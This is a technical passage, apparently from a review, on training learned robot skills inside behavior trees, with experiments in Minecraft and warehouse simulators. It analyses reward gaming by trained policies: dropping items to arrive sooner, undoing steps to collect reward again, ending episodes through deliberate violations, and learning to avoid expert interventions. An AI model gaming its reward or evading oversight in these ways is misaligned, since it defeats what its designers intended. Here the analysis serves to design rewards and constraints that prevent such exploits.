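*BehaVerify* lists three definitions of the Parallel node in the literature. Some sources require all children to succeed, some require at least *m*, and one requires a satisfactory subset. A designer who can name the subset can make Landed Softly compulsory. NVIDIA's version requires every child to succeed by default, according to its *Built-in Node Library*, so the designer has to lower the threshold deliberately.

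A Parallel node with memory can add up successes from different times. For example, each arm of a two-armed robot might have to cover its own marker with a box. The left arm covers its marker, returns success and gets no more ticks. The right arm then moves the same box onto the other marker. In Ghiorzi and colleagues' code, the success count reaches two and the node succeeds, although only one marker is covered.

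Finally, a decorator is an inner node that has one child and can change that child's result. Ghiorzi and colleagues define one called Force, which can turn a failure into a success. It suits an optional step whose failure should not stop the rest of the tree. The designer should base the reward on the condition underneath, not on the decorator's output, because otherwise failing quickly would earn as much as succeeding.

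### After the training episode ends

When Kartašev and colleagues train a skill, the episode ends the first time its postcondition holds, but the finished tree keeps ticking. If the skill has broken something that another condition checks, the robot has to spend time repairing it.

Suppose a robot is carrying an item to the goal using the skill Move, whose postcondition is At Goal, and the robot drives faster without the item. If training rewards only At Goal and continues after the item falls, a policy that drops the item earns more reward than one that carries it, because the robot arrives sooner.

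In the finished tree, Have Item fails on the tick after the drop, so Grasp takes over and picks the item up. Then Move regains control and drops it again. If Move always takes this shortcut, the robot never delivers anything. Rietz and colleagues saw a milder version in their warehouse, where a Move skill trained without regard for the rest of the tree sometimes dropped the box, and control switched back and forth between skills.

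A dropped item during the drive and a cracked corner after the delivery can both raise the reward in training. The drop then makes the finished tree take longer, so a designer who measures completion time will probably notice it. The cracked corner is not penalized in training or in the finished tree, because no condition checks for it.

A skill can also cause trouble by barely satisfying its condition. Colledanchise and Ögren describe a tree in which a robot recharges whenever its battery is below 20% and otherwise does its main task. The robot repeatedly charges to slightly above 20%, starts work, drops back to 20% and returns to the charger. A charging skill trained with this condition as its reward would gain nothing by charging further, since its episode ends at the threshold. They solve the problem by changing the condition so that a robot that has started charging continues to 100%.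 The same change would give a learned skill a better target.

### Operating regions and active constraint conditions

To work out which conditions a skill can break without losing control, we need the exact set of states in which it has control. Ögren and Sprague build this set from an influence region *I*ᵢ, the states in which the tick can reach node *i*. It follows from the node's place in the tree:

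- for the root, *I*ᵢ is the set of all states;
- for a first child, *I*ᵢ is the same as its parent's;
- for a later child of a Sequence, *I*ᵢ = *I*ₛ ∩ *S*ₛ, where *s* is the sibling just before it;
- for a later child of a Fallback, *I*ᵢ = *I*ₛ ∩ *F*ₛ.

The operating region is then Ωᵢ = *I*ᵢ ∩ *R*ᵢ, where *R*ᵢ contains the states in which the node returns running. Every state in which the whole tree is running belongs to the operating region of exactly one leaf.

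Kartašev and colleagues use the same structure to find the conditions that a skill must not disturb. An active constraint condition, or ACC, is a condition that has to be true for the skill to keep control, other than the skill's own preconditions. For the backward-chained warehouse tree, the two definitions give the following:

| Skill | Operating region (with Safe true and Item Placed false) | ACCs |
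|---|---|---|
| Move (to the item) | Item neither held nor near | Safe |
| Grasp | Item near but not held | Safe |
| Move (to the goal) | Item held, robot not at the goal | Safe, Have Item |
| Place | Item held, robot at the goal | Safe |

Both uses of Move may share one policy, but only the second has Have Item as an ACC, because during the first the robot is still on its way to the item and has nothing to drop.

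Kartašev and colleagues give the example of an agent in a simulator based on Minecraft. Its priorities, in order, are to stay safe from fire, stay safe from hostile characters and get food. To get food it can kill a cow, which requires a sword, and to reach the cow it runs a skill called Chase Cow. The skill's postcondition is being close to the cow, and its ACCs are Safe From Fire, Safe From Hostiles and Has Sword.

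Suppose that Chase Cow does not account for fire, and there is a fire between the agent and the cow. The agent runs toward the cow and gets too close to the flames. Safe From Fire fails, so the tree switches to Escape Fire, which moves the agent away. Safe From Fire then succeeds and Chase Cow takes over again, with the fire still in the way. The agent can repeat this forever. Escape Fire achieves its postcondition every time, and Chase Cow moves the agent toward its target as trained, so neither skill looks faulty when tested alone. Rietz and colleagues observed the same kind of loop in a simple two-dimensional simulation, where a goal-reaching skill kept driving the agent into an unsafe region and a safety skill kept driving it back out.

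The list of ACCs leaves out achievements that no longer matter. The agent needs materials and a crafting table to make the sword, but once it has the sword, it can lose both without consequence. A rule that protected every completed step would restrict the skill for no benefit.

The list also depends heavily on the order of the tree. The Defeat Hostile skill has only one ACC, Safe From Fire. Has Sword comes later in the tree, so a policy that breaks the sword in a fight keeps control and incurs no ACC penalty. If the agent is hungry, it will have to make another sword before it can kill the cow, but the extra steps count against a different skill.

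A skill's ACCs also omit its own preconditions. Place is supposed to start with the item in hand at the goal, but neither condition is among its ACCs. If Place drops the item outside the goal area, the robot has to fetch it again, but no ACC penalty applies. The plain reward still discourages this failure, because Item Placed stays false and the policy does not get the reward of 1000.

### The convergence theorem

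Ögren and Sprague give conditions under which a tree is certain to finish. Number the skills from 1 to *N* in the intended order of work, and let *S*₀ be the success region of the root. For each skill, define the convergence set

*C*ᵢ = Ωᵢ ∪ Ωᵢ₊₁ ∪ … ∪ Ω*ₙ* ∪ *S*₀, with *n* = *N*.

It contains the skill's own operating region, the operating regions of all later skills, and success. The theorem has two requirements for every skill *i*:

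1. While skill *i* has control, the state stays in *C*ᵢ.
2. There is a time limit τ such that if *x*(*t*) lies in Ωᵢ, then *x*(*t* + τ) does not.

If each skill leaves its operating region within time τ and never falls back to an earlier one, a state that starts in *C*₁ reaches *S*₀ within *N*τ. This is because the state passes through at most *N* regions and spends at most τ in each. With four warehouse skills and a limit of one minute each, the job takes at most four minutes.

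Rietz and colleagues restate the theorem for discrete time steps and leave out a constraint set that Ögren and Sprague include for trees that will become part of larger ones. Rietz and colleagues' formula has *j* > *i* where the original has *j* ≥ *i*, but the sets they list for the warehouse include each skill's own region, as the original requires. The set for Place is Ω for Place together with *S*₀. The set for Move on the way to the goal also includes Move's own region.

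The theorem's conclusion is only about reaching *S*₀, the states in which the root's checked conditions make it succeed. Ögren and Sprague assume that the designer chose this region "to capture the set of desired outcomes". If Item Placed accepts a cracked item, a cracked item also counts as success under the theorem. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the state stays in *S*₀ after reaching it.

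The requirement to stay in *C*ᵢ excludes some rough behavior. An item dropped from one meter falls for about 0.45 seconds, or roughly four ticks at ten ticks per second. During the fall, the robot no longer holds the item and Item Placed is still false, so the state is back in Grasp's operating region. The theorem therefore does not cover a Place skill that drops the item from that height. Rietz and colleagues also call the drop invalid under their progress constraints, which limit a skill's actions so that the state stays in *C*ᵢ. But the drop is excluded because the robot temporarily loses the item, not because the landing is hard. A skill that slams the item onto the floor without letting go can meet both requirements, and it allows a smaller τ because it finishes sooner.

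The guarantee applies to skills that never fall back, which is a demanding requirement for a learned policy. Ögren and Sprague also report a probabilistic version. If each skill moves forward with probability at least *p* and otherwise falls back, the expected number of switches before success is at most *N*/*p*ᴺ. For four skills, the bound is about 6 when *p* = 0.9 and 64 when *p* = 0.5, but the probability of eventual success is 1 in both cases. Skills that often undo each other's work can therefore still have a high success rate when the time limit is generous.

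The requirements are sufficient but not necessary, and falling back is sometimes right, as when a robot may have to put an item down to clear its path. *Improving the performance of Learned Controllers in Behavior Trees* (Kartašev and Ögren, 2023) notes that in many problems the best policy crosses the boundary between two regions more than once. *An Extended Convergence Result for Behaviour Tree Controllers* (Sprague and Ögren, 2023) proves a more general theorem that allows cycles between subtrees and includes several earlier results as special cases. The theorem still defines convergence as reaching a desired part of the state space, so the choice of conditions matters just as much.

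An engineer with a good model of the robot can enforce the first requirement using a control barrier function, a mathematical test of whether a command will keep the state inside a given set. The controller then picks the permitted command closest to the skill's original command. Conditions can conflict, for example if the charger lies outside the safe area. Ögren and Sprague's method then keeps as many constraints as it can, starting with the highest priority, so conditions late in the order are the least protected. The method does not protect conditions that are not checked.

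### When undoing a step earns reward

The episode ends when a policy receives the plain postcondition reward, so the policy cannot collect it twice. Other designs, including some trees that compute the learner's reward, let the episode continue and reward each change in a condition. A policy may then gain more reward by undoing a finished step and doing it again.

Suppose a condition pays *r* when it becomes true and costs *p* when it becomes false. If a policy makes it false now and restores it *k* steps later, the discounted value of the whole maneuver is

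−*p* + *r*γᵏ.

Toggling increases the discounted return when *p* < *r*γᵏ. With *r* = 1, γ = 0.99 and *k* = 10, the threshold is 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.90. Even with a penalty of 0.5 for undoing a step, each toggle yields a net gain of about 0.40.

| Steps until the condition is true again | Toggling pays if *p* is below |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 |
| 10 | 0.90 |
| 50 | 0.61 |
| 100 | 0.37 |

Quick toggles need the largest penalty because a robot that can put an item down and pick it up again in a few steps can gain much more than one that has to drive across the warehouse to restore the condition.

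The gains also accumulate. If the policy undoes the condition again one step after restoring it, each cycle lasts *k* + 1 steps and an endless series of cycles is worth

(−*p* + *r*γᵏ) / (1 − γᵏ⁺¹).

For *k* = 10 and no penalty, this is about 8.6, compared with a reward of 1 for achieving the condition once. With *p* = 0.5, it is still about 3.9.

These figures compare toggling with doing nothing. If the policy has other work to do, toggling also delays the reward for that work. Let *V* be the value of carrying on from the current state without toggling. A single toggle followed by the same work pays only if

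*p* < *r*γᵏ − *V*(1 − γᵏ).

With *V* = 5, the threshold for a 10-step toggle falls from 0.90 to about 0.43. The incentive to take the shortcut is therefore greatest near the end of a task, when little other reward remains.

Setting *p* equal to *r* is a safe choice, because every toggle then loses reward with discounting and nets zero without it. But the penalty has to apply to the policy that breaks the condition. In the fire example, Chase Cow makes Safe From Fire false and Escape Fire makes it true again. If a designer trains the two separately, Chase Cow will not learn to go around the flames from a penalty in Escape Fire's reward.

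## Experiments that reward the postcondition and penalize undoing earlier steps

The most direct test of a postcondition-only reward uses the Minecraft agent from the fire-and-cow example. In a study released as a preprint in 2021 and presented at the robotics conference IROS in 2023, Kartašev and colleagues trained two of the agent's skills with four versions of the reward, then measured how often the finished tree broke conditions it had already satisfied.

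### The simulator and the four rewards

The agent acts in Project Malmö, a Microsoft Research platform built on the Minecraft engine. The game keeps running while the policy computes its next action, so the policy has limited time to compute it, as it would on a real robot.

The two trained skills are Chase Cow and Defeat Hostile. The postcondition of Defeat Hostile is Safe From Hostiles. Both skills have Safe From Fire as an active constraint condition (ACC), and Chase Cow also has Safe From Hostiles and Has Sword as ACCs.

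The reward adds a third constant to the plain postcondition reward. The policy receives *M*ₚ = 1000 for reaching the success region and *M*ₜ = −0.1 for an ordinary step. If a step does not reach the success region and leaves one of the skill's ACCs false, the policy receives *M*ₐ꜀꜀ instead. The setups differed in the value of *M*ₐ꜀꜀ and in whether violating an ACC ended the training episode.

| Setup | *M*ₐ꜀꜀ | Does a violation end the episode? |
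|---|---|---|
| Postcondition only | 0 | No |
| Penalty | −10 | No |
| Ending | 0 | Yes |
| Penalty and ending | −1000 | Yes |

When a violation ends an episode, the game continues while the rest of the tree takes over and repairs the condition. A new episode starts once the skill has control again, so the skill trains from the kinds of states it will encounter in the finished tree. In the other two setups, the episode continues through the violation, so a policy can earn the full 1000 in a way that would make it lose control in the finished tree.

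Because the formula checks for success first, a policy that reaches the cow and steps into the fire on the same tick receives 1000 and no penalty, even when *M*ₐ꜀꜀ is −1000. The zeros in the table also conflict with Kartašev and colleagues' requirement that *M*ₐ꜀꜀ be lower than *M*ₜ. Since 0 is higher than −0.1, the table, read literally, gives a step in the fire a slightly higher reward than an ordinary step. The zero may mean only that there is no extra penalty, and the difference is small next to a reward of 1000.

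### Two scenarios, two different results

Kartašev and colleagues trained each policy for 2 million steps, then ran the whole tree for 1000 episodes in each of two scenarios. In scenario 1, the agent starts near a hostile character and is not hungry, so it never needs Chase Cow. In scenario 2, it starts hungry but safe and may need both skills.

| Setup | Scenario 1: episodes with a violation | Steps in violation (mean) | Steps to finish (mean) | Scenario 2: episodes with a violation | Steps in violation (mean) | Steps to finish (mean) |
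|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Postcondition only | 20.8% | 2.1 | 446 | 100% | 790 | 952 |
| Penalty | 5.6% | 0.4 | 422 | 18.6% | 134 | 303 |
| Ending | 3.4% | 0.24 | 437 | 1.1% | 6.7 | 184 |
| Penalty and ending | 2.9% | 0.15 | 460 | 0% | 0 | 176 |

In scenario 1, combining the penalty with ending the episode cut the share of episodes with a violation from 20.8% to 2.9%, but the tree took slightly longer to finish. Avoiding violations could save little time because an agent that has stepped into a fire can step out again. The postcondition-only policy spent an average of 2.1 steps per episode in violation, or about 10 in each episode that had one. Kartašev and colleagues report no repeated training runs, so the small differences in completion time may come from chance variation in training.

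In scenario 2 the same change eliminated violations and cut completion time from 952 steps to 176. Violations take long to repair in this scenario because an agent that comes too close to a hostile character on its way to the cow has to fight before it can resume the chase. The figures fit this explanation well. The postcondition-only policy spent 790 of its 952 steps in violation, and the remaining 162 are close to the best policy's total of 176.

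With the penalty alone, the policy averaged 134 steps in violation per episode. Only 18.6% of episodes had any violations, but in those it averaged about 720 steps in violation, which is almost as bad as the postcondition-only policy.

Kartašev and colleagues report scenario 2 inconsistently. A footnote to the results table gives the violated condition as "Safe from Fire", while the text attributes the results to violations of Safe From Hostiles and the fights that follow. The text is more plausible, because scenario 1 shows that leaving a fire takes a few steps and a fight takes hundreds. The scenario 1 table has the same footnote, so the one for scenario 2 may be a copying error. If it is correct, the explanation based on fights has much less support.

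### Harm to conditions the tree already checks

The study measures only violations of conditions that the designer had put in the tree, not every departure from what the designer intended. If the agent had trampled a field of crops while running Chase Cow, the results would be the same, because no condition covers crops.

The study also does not test whether a skill met its own postcondition in an unintended way. For example, if Safe From Hostiles checks only the distance to the nearest hostile character, Defeat Hostile could satisfy it by running away. Kartašev and colleagues write that all the agents eventually defeated the hostile character, so there is no sign that this happened, but it would not show up in violation counts or completion times.

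Still, the postcondition-only results are some evidence about unstated wishes. That policy's reward did not penalize provoking a hostile character, just as it did not penalize trampling crops. In every episode of scenario 2, the policy broke the condition that its reward left out, which suggests that it would also damage other things on a convenient route. This is an inference from one scenario, in which a hostile character was near the route.

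### Why ending the episode works

In both scenarios, ending the episode affected violations more than the penalty of 10 did. Kartašev and colleagues explain that a policy can no longer reach the positive reward if its episode ends early.

Ending an episode early can lose a lot of reward even with no explicit penalty. Suppose Chase Cow is certain to reach the cow on its 100th step. With γ = 0.99, the default in Stable-Baselines3's *PPO* documentation, the discounted return from continuing is about 363. A policy that steps into the fire ends the episode and loses all of it.

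A penalty of 10 per step in violation is much weaker. Without discounting, it lowers the return as much as a detour of about 100 steps, so the policy should almost always go around. With discounting, a delay also reduces the value of the final reward. If carrying on is worth 500, each step of delay loses about 5, so one step in violation lowers the return no more than a two-step detour. This may be why the penalty alone left violations in 18.6% of episodes.

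*CaT* (Chane-Sane, Leziart and colleagues, 2024) applies the same principle to walking robots. It multiplies a robot's current and future rewards by 1 − δ whenever the robot breaks a constraint, where δ grows with the size of the violation. Training therefore favors policies that satisfy the constraints. This argument assumes that rewards are never negative, but the postcondition reward can be negative because it includes a penalty of 0.1 per step.

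How the learning software records the end of an episode also matters. In *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026), an expert could stop a policy during training, which ended the episode. The policy learned to avoid these stops even though they carried no penalty, but its success rate collapsed. The remedy was to treat each stop as a truncation, which ends the episode but still counts the estimated value of the next state in the learning update. If a designer recorded an ACC violation this way, the policy would no longer lose its future reward, and most of the benefit of ending the episode would disappear.

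### When a violation becomes a way out

A policy that is unlikely to succeed has little future reward to lose, and it loses 0.1 for every step it keeps trying. In the setup where breaking an ACC ends the episode without a penalty, the policy can avoid further losses by breaking one to end the episode early. The calculation below is an inference from the reward constants. Kartašev and colleagues did not report any policy that behaved this way, and they do not give the maximum episode length, so the limit of 1000 steps is an assumption.

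Breaking an ACC on the first step gives a total reward of 0. Trying for all 1000 steps costs 100 and earns 1000 with probability *q*, so carrying on is better only if

1000*q* − 100 > 0,

or *q* > 10%. If success would come earlier, the policy saves some of the step costs and the threshold is slightly lower. Discounting changes the picture considerably. The step costs then add up to only about 10, but a late success is worth much less than 1000.

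| Step on which success would come | Leaving is better if *q* is below (no discounting) | The same, with γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.2% | 2.7% |
| 200 | 9.3% | 7.3% |
| 300 | 9.3% | 20% |
| 400 | 9.4% | 55% |
| 1000 | 10% | always better |

With discounting, even a certain success is not worth waiting for if it is more than about 460 steps away.

The trained policies in scenario 2 finished within about 180 steps on average and broke conditions in only 1.1% of episodes, so they were far from the range where leaving would earn more reward. The danger is greatest early in training, when a policy rarely succeeds. If it learns to walk into the fire then, it may never train long enough to find the cow.

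Researchers have seen similar behavior elsewhere. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) calls the tendency to end an episode early "termination bias" and reports that an imitation learner with a negative reward failed when its episodes could end in several ways. In *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning* (2025), a small negative reward on every step made it optimal for a game agent to end the game.

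*Learning Native Reflection in Unified Models with Interleaved Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measured premature stopping more closely, in a system that repairs its own images and decides when to stop. It compared two rewards. The first penalized stopping on an incorrect image. The second added a bonus for stopping on a correct image and a penalty for editing a correct one, which lowered the confidence needed to make stopping worthwhile from 100% to 50%. Under the second reward, final accuracy fell from 82 to 79, and 112 of the 116 remaining failures were incorrect images that the policy had declared finished. The task is very different from chasing a cow, but the result shows that a policy can learn to quit too soon when the reward favors stopping before the policy is sure it has succeeded.

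### Choosing the penalty

The study's penalty of 1000 removes the incentive to end an episode by breaking an ACC. Under the same assumed limit, a policy that does nothing loses at most 100, or about 10 with discounting, which is far less than the penalty. In *Safe Exploration by Solving Early Terminated MDP*, Sun, Xu and colleagues (2021) prove a general version of this result for deterministic problems of fixed length. If the reward for ending an episode at a violation is low enough, the best policy is also the best one that obeys the constraints.

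Training episodes also end when the agent dies, and the reward has no separate penalty for death. In Defeat Hostile, losing to the hostile character breaks no ACC, because the skill's only ACC concerns fire. A policy that is unlikely to win could therefore avoid further per-step penalties by dying, even in the setup with the penalty of 1000. This is also an inference, and the trained agents did win their fights.

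A designer could instead set the step cost to zero. Leaving would then never earn more than carrying on, and discounting would still favor speed. *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* (Belmonte-Baeza, Cazorla and colleagues, 2026) recommends a similar change for a four-legged robot with an arm. It uses the method of Chane-Sane and colleagues, in which a violation scales down penalties as well as rewards. A policy that exceeds a torque limit, for example, also receives a smaller penalty for using too much power. The paper argues that designers should express every such term as a positive reward for good behavior, so that a violation can only reduce the total.

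A policy can still take risks to save time after the step cost is removed. Suppose a safe route takes 200 steps and a risky one takes 100, and any violation on the risky route happens at the start. With γ = 0.99 and no penalty, the risky route is better unless it causes a violation more than about 65% of the time. A penalty of 1000 lowers that threshold to about 17%.

But a large penalty can also discourage the policy from trying. Suppose each attempt leads quickly to either success or a violation. With a penalty of 1000, an attempt is better than standing still for 1000 steps only if it succeeds at least 45% of the time, or about 50% with discounting. An untrained policy may succeed far less often. *RLVP* (2026) calls a policy that avoids penalties by doing nothing useful an "inaction trap", and advises designers to penalize harmful actions but never a lack of progress. The ACC penalty follows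 this advice, but it can still be too large. A penalty slightly larger than the total reward lost by standing still would remove the incentive to end the episode early with a violation, without making inaction attractive, but it would do little to discourage the risky route.

The number of conditions also matters. Chase Cow has three ACCs, but Chane-Sane and colleagues' walking robot had more than 60 constraint terms. When they ended the episode at any violation, following Sun and colleagues, the policy earned no reward at all. Their gentler version earned an average reward of 682.9 and broke the torque limits only 0.5% of the time. For soft constraints, they raised the maximum chance of termination from 5% to 25% during training, which let the policy make mistakes and recover from them. A behavior tree with dozens of ACCs might need a similar approach.

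In the warehouse, a penalty similar to Kartašev and colleagues' also reduced violations without eliminating them. The share of episodes that violated Have Item fell from 54.55% to 13.77%, and Rietz and colleagues reached zero only by forbidding the actions that caused the violations.

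## Experiments that forbid actions which undo earlier steps

Rietz and colleagues use progress constraints, which at every time step remove the actions that would undo a step the tree has already completed. A penalty would lower the reward for these actions but leave them available. The constraints do not depend on the reward, so there is no penalty to tune.

### From the tree to a set of permitted actions

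The method starts from the convergence sets in Ögren and Sprague's theorem, which exclude any return to an earlier step. For example, the state leaves Place's set if the robot drives away from the goal with the item or drops it in the wrong spot.

These sets cover a skill's own preconditions, such as Have Item for Place, as well as the active constraint conditions (ACCs) that Kartašev and colleagues used for their penalty. Progress constraints also work for any behavior tree, whereas the earlier method needs a backward-chained one.

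The next step is to label states. The label *l*(*x*) is positive if and only if the state *x* lies in the skill's convergence set. The tree's conditions determine this set, so software can compute the label without human help, but the label ignores anything the tree does not check, such as a cracked corner.

A rule that forbids only actions whose next state has a bad label can take effect too late. Rietz and colleagues showed this in a two-dimensional test world, where a point-shaped agent has to reach a goal without entering an unsafe area. Next to that area is a slope where the agent's actions have no effect, and it slides into the unsafe area. The condition Safe is still true at the top of the slope, so a rule that looks one step ahead lets the agent step onto the slope and forbids actions only after the agent has lost control.

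The method therefore learns a feasibility function *Q*(*x*, *u*), which scores an action *u* in state *x* by how bad things will get later, assuming that the agent does its best from then on. Rietz and colleagues take the equation from earlier work on robot safety:

*Q*(*x*, *u*) = (1 − γ) *l*(*x*) + γ min[ *l*(*x*), max over *u*′ of *Q*(*f*(*x*, *u*), *u*′) ].

- *l*(*x*) is the label of the current state.
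- *f*(*x*, *u*) is the state that follows the action. The learner has no formula for *f*, so it uses recorded transitions.
- The maximum over *u*′ is the score of the best next action. An action does not lose points for a later mistake that the agent can still avoid.
- The minimum keeps the lower of the current label and the best available future. A single bad state ahead lowers the score, however good the states after it are. In an ordinary value function, rewards add up, so later gains can make up for a violation.
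- γ is a number between 0 and 1 that plays a similar role to the discount factor for rewards. Together with the term (1 − γ) *l*(*x*), it ensures that repeated updates converge. As γ approaches 1, the answer approaches the true worst case.

An action is permissible if its score is at least 0.

Suppose the label is 1 inside the set and −1 outside it, and an action makes a violation unavoidable *k* steps later. Solving the equation backward from the violation gives the action a score of 1 − 2γᵏ. An action scores 1 if the agent can stay in the set forever afterward.

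| Steps until the violation | Score with γ = 0.99 | Score with γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.98 | −0.80 |
| 5 | −0.90 | −0.18 |
| 10 | −0.81 | 0.30 |
| 50 | −0.21 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 0.27 | 1.00 |

With γ = 0.99, the rule rejects actions up to 68 steps before the violation, but with γ = 0.9 it rejects them only up to 6 steps before. On a slope that takes ten steps to slide down, the estimator with γ = 0.9 would permit the step that leads to the violation. γ therefore limits how long a delay between action and violation the method can handle.

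Rietz and colleagues describe a binary label that equals 1 inside the set, but they don't give its value outside. If that value were 0, no exact score could be negative and the rule would permit every action, so their software presumably uses a negative value or a higher cutoff.

By the definition, the slope lies inside the convergence set of the goal-reaching skill, because Safe is still true there and the skill still has control. They write that it lies outside. The estimator finds a smaller set, the states from which the agent can stay in the convergence set permanently.

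### Masking actions and training in order

Once the estimator can score actions, an action mask sets the probability of every rejected action to zero before the policy chooses. In the warehouse, the mask removes actions from a list of 6,250. The mask can change from one tick to the next, because a command that is harmless at low speed may be irreversible at high speed.

The mask also depends on where in the tree a skill is running. For Move, it removes the suction cup's release command only on the way to the goal.

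Training follows the intended order of work:

1. Train an estimator for the next skill's convergence set, using all the transitions recorded so far.
2. Train the skill itself with the resulting mask, and record its transitions.
3. Go on to the following skill, using the finished skills to bring the robot to its starting states.

The first skill has no predecessor to supply data. In the warehouse, Move already has to respect Safe, so Rietz and colleagues trained its estimator on 5 million transitions from a skill without constraints, 5% of the 100 million that the policy itself needed. In the two-dimensional world, the data came from training the skill that leaves the unsafe area, so the estimator required no extra data collection.

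In both cases, an agent had to break the constraint before another could learn to respect it. This is harmless in a simulator, but on a real robot those first transitions might include collisions with a forklift, unless engineers can derive the constraint from a model.

The mask enforces only one of the theorem's two requirements, that the state stays in the convergence set. The other requirement, that each skill leaves its operating region within a time limit, still depends on the reward, because a skill that stands still forever violates no progress constraint.

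### The two-dimensional task

The agent in the test world chooses among 25 accelerations and has 200 steps to reach the goal. Its tree contains one condition, Safe, and two skills, Safety and Goal. Safety controls the agent inside the unsafe area and receives a reward of -1 for every step there. Goal controls the agent everywhere else and receives a negative reward based on the agent's distance from the goal. Rietz and colleagues compared four methods, with five training runs each.

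An agent without a tree learned to drive straight through the unsafe area. This was sensible under its reward, which let it trade safety for time. The agent received −1 per step for each unfinished subtask, and the two subtasks were staying safe and reaching the goal. Without discounting, the short route therefore gets a higher total reward whenever it spends fewer steps in the unsafe area than the detour would add.

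The tree without constraints did worse because it never reached the goal. Goal and Safety got stuck in the same kind of loop as Chase Cow and Escape Fire. Goal's reward did not include safety, so its training did not favor a detour.

With a penalty for violations, the tree took roughly 1 million steps to learn the task and broke the constraint during training. With progress constraints, it took roughly 100,000 steps, and Goal never entered the unsafe area, even during training. Rietz and colleagues attribute the penalized tree's slower learning to the large penalties, which destabilized training.

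### The warehouse

For the warehouse, they trained Move, Grasp and Place separately, then ran the whole tree for 1000 episodes in an arrangement not used in training. An agent without a tree did not converge within their computing budget. The table gives the other results, including those for two variants in which they added the constraints only after training.

| Method | Success | Timeout | Failure | Mean steps to finish | Episodes with a dropped item | Episodes with Safe violated |
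|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraints | 78% | 3% | 19% | 1187 | 54.55% | 37.66% |
| No constraints in training, added afterward | 44% | 31% | 25% | 2782 | 0.20% | 34.37% |
| Penalty | 83% | 1% | 16% | 1155 | 13.77% | 43.46% |
| Penalty in training, constraints added afterward | 82% | 1% | 17% | 1208 | 1.10% | 27.27% |
| Constraints throughout | 93% | 0% | 7% | 1006 | 0% | 19.30% |

"Dropped item" here means a violation of Have Item. Without constraints there were 1211 such violations, an average of about 2.2 per episode that had any, which fits the back-and-forth between Move and Grasp that Rietz and colleagues describe. The penalty reduced the number to 155. Applying constraints throughout training eliminated both these and the less common violations of At Goal. Finishing times also varied less, with a standard deviation of 303 steps instead of 959.

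The Safe condition was much harder to protect. More episodes had a violation with the penalty than with no constraint, and the full method still had one in nearly a fifth of its episodes. This is probably because the robot alone decides whether to release the suction cup, while its distance from the forklift also depends on the forklift's movements, which the robot cannot control and has to learn from data. A forklift may also close in on the robot until no action is safe, and masking actions cannot prevent a violation then. Rietz and colleagues say the method may be limited by insufficient data for its estimators.

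An episode can count as a success even if the robot violates Safe. With constraints, 19.3% of episodes violated Safe, but only 7% failed and none timed out, so at least 12% of all episodes succeeded despite a violation. The constrained method still does better if only episodes without a violation count as successes. At least 73.7% of its episodes meet that standard, compared with at most 62.4% for unconstrained skills and at most 56.6% for skills trained with a penalty.

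The comparison with penalties is less decisive than the gap between 83% and 93% suggests. The penalty baseline resembles Kartašev and colleagues' method but does not assume a positive task reward. In their study, a penalty worked best when a violation also ended the training episode and made the policy lose a large future reward. Rietz and colleagues do not say that their baseline ends episodes, so the warehouse result may not apply to the strongest form of the penalty method. They also report no repeated training runs for the warehouse, so the gap could be due to luck in training, even though a thousand episodes are enough to rule out luck in the evaluation.

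The mask also made Place quicker to train, settling after about 13 million steps compared with 22 million without constraints. Rietz and colleagues explain that the mask removes all actions that release the box, so the policy does not have to explore them.

If that explanation is taken literally and the robot can never release the box, it can satisfy Item Placed only while still holding the box, so the check accepts an unfinished delivery. A more natural reading is that the mask permits release once the box is in position, because the next state then counts as success. Rietz and colleagues do not define Item Placed precisely enough to decide between these readings.

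### Adding the constraints after training

A designer who values modularity might train each skill freely and add the mask when the skills go into a tree. Adding this late constraint to the unconstrained skills nearly eliminated dropped items but cut success from 78% to 44%. Of the 34 percentage points lost, 28 became timeouts and 6 became failures.

Rietz and colleagues explain that the policies had never had to work with the smaller set of actions. As an example, they give the Place skill, which might have learned to drop the item from an unsafe height. Once the mask forbids the drop, the skill has no other way to finish and runs out of time. They did not report how many of the timeouts occurred during Place.

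The unconstrained skills had most likely learned to rely on the forbidden actions. If they had rarely used those actions, removing them would have made little difference. Late constraints lowered success by only one point for the skills trained with a penalty, which had already learned to avoid most violations. An estimator that wrongly rejected many good actions would probably have hurt both groups, so it is unlikely to explain the larger loss in the unconstrained skills.

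This does not show that they relied on gaming Item Placed. Rietz and colleagues attribute the dropped items to Move, which lost the box on the way to the goal. A Move skill that usually drops the box early has little practice at driving with it, and may get stuck when the mask forces it to keep holding on. That would also cause timeouts, even if no skill gamed its postcondition. A drop by Place would appear in the same column of the results, because Have Item becomes false during the fall. A log of which skill released each item, and from what height, would distinguish the two explanations.

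The decline from 78% to 44% also does not measure the effect of a postcondition reward, because all the warehouse skills learned from distance-based rewards rather than from the postcondition alone. The incentive for Place may still be similar. Its distance rewards add up to the same total whether the arm lowers the box or drops it, so the small time penalty favors dropping it, as it does under the plain postcondition reward.

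### Control barrier functions and the opposite mismatch

With a control barrier function, engineers compute the permitted actions from a model of the robot instead of learning them. Özkahraman and Ögren (2020), in *Combining Control Barrier Functions and Behavior Trees for Multi-Agent Underwater Coverage Missions*, did this for teams of underwater vehicles. The designer writes a function *h*(*x*) that is zero or positive exactly in the safe states. A command *u* is permissible if

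(d*h*/d*x*) *f*(*x*, *u*) ≥ −α(*h*(*x*)),

where *f* now gives the rate at which the state changes. The left side is therefore the rate at which *h* changes. The function α is zero at zero and grows with *h*, so the robot may approach the boundary quickly from far away but has to slow down as it gets closer. For example, let *h* be the distance to a shelf in meters and let α(*h*) = *h*. The robot may then approach at up to 2 meters per second from 2 meters away and at half a meter per second from half a meter away. At the shelf it may not move closer at all.

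The slope is a problem for this method too. If *h* measures only the distance to the unsafe area, no command satisfies the inequality near the bottom of the slope, because commands have no effect there. The designer has to know about the slope and write an *h* that excludes it, whereas the feasibility estimator can learn to exclude it from recorded examples of sliding.

In 2025 Kartašev, Wagner and Ögren presented a paper on using control barrier functions to constrain learned skills in backward-chained trees, according to *Publications by Petter Ögren*, a list from KTH, the Swedish university where he works.

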